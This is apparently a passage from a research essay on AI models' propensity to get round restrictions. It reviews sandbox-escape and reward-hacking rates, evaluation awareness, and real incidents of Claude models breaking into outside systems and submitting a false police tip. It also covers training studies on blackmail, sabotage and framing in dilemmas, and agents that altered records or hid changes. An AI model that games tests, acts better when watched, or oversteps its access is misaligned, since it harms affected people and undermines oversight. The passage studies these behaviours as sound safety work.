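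The later models were also more capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's performance and safety, Mythos 5.1 at least matched Mythos 5 in cybersecurity. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that Opus 5.5 at least matched Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5. METR (2026), which tests AI models independently, judged Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable on tasks with verifiable results than Fable 5.1, a version of the previous Mythos model with stricter safeguards. Nearly all of the fall in violations came between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5. From Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2, capability rose again but the violation rate hardly changed.

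An earlier set of Claude models shows a less regular pattern, in which reward hacking rose with one step up in capability and fell with the next. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's alignment tests, gives reward hacking rates for tasks on a computer desktop in which models were instructed not to hack. The rate was 20.6 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 31.6 percent for Opus 4.6, and 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 belongs to a more capable class of models than Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes it as the company's most capable model to that date.

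The fall in the sandbox test has several possible explanations. Mythos 5.2 may have left the sandbox less often because it could complete more of the tasks with what was inside. Researchers could check this by including tasks that no model can complete from inside. Anthropic may also have trained the newer models against this kind of behaviour, in which case the low rate might not extend to other restrictions.

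One worry is that Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it recognizes a test. cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's figures on this in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that the model took a situation to be a test and that this shaped one of its choices. It found such signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

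A rough calculation shows how much awareness it would take to explain the sandbox result. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never leaves the sandbox when it recognizes a test, and otherwise leaves it as often as Mythos 5 did. If s is the share of scenarios that it recognizes, then

violation rate = (1 − s) × 39%

With s at 43 percent, the rate would be about 22 percent, far above the 3.1 percent that Anthropic observed. Awareness could explain the whole fall only if s were about 92 percent.

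That is possible. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. But a model can consider this possibility without acting on it, and the model may have recognized the sandbox test more or less easily than the institute's. Awareness could therefore account for most of the improvement or for very little. Researchers could test this by varying how realistic the same scenarios are and checking whether the violation rate changes.

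### Incidents on real systems

Reports from outside simulated environments help check these results. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

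These incidents show that models sometimes get round restrictions on real systems, but not that more capable models do so more often. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest class of models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). To compare models, one would also need to know how often each had the opportunity to get round restrictions.

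Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an earlier incident, in which the UK institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs (21 percent), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 11 to 35 percent. Even 11 percent is high, though it applies only to this exercise.

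The rate of incidents also depends heavily on which transcripts one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic found three of them in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only those three and one more, or one in 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models had no opportunity to break into other systems.

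In all four cases, the instructions told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. If the model believed the instructions, it was more like a driver who misses a speed limit sign than one who speeds on purpose. Either way, the model affected the organizations whose systems it entered.

Violations seem rare in everyday use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same online summary as *Section 4a*, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found models circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of responses. That could still mean up to 1,000 cases in every 10 million responses. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

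### What training can change

Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the best way to learn what affects propensity is to change only the training of a single model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues did this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), mainly with Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. These acts are more serious than exploiting a faulty test, and how often a model does one may not predict how often it does the other.

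The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of dilemma, after different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Examples of an AI giving advice to people with ethical dilemmas | close to zero |

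Thousands of examples of good conduct made only a modest difference by themselves. Examples that included reasons worked much better. The advice examples, in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, worked best even though they looked least like the test. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of the most effective dilemma examples.

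This is the best evidence here that propensity can change without a corresponding change in capability. All four versions started from the same model, and the extra training was not meant to make it better or worse at blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that identical training in good behaviour can produce different values, depending on which documents about the model's intended character it was trained on beforehand.

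A model that behaves well in a test may still misbehave elsewhere. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on dilemmas like those in the test, the models did better on the test but no better on separate audits of their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a dilemma had a name other than Claude, possibly because some of its training applied only to the Claude character.

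Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in the test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time. This result does not show that the problem is solved, because in later case studies Anthropic described agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice examples are a partial exception. They improved behaviour in dilemmas quite unlike the training conversations, and the resulting model also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader audit. Training can carry over to new situations but often doesn't, so developers have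 to test models in situations the training did not cover.
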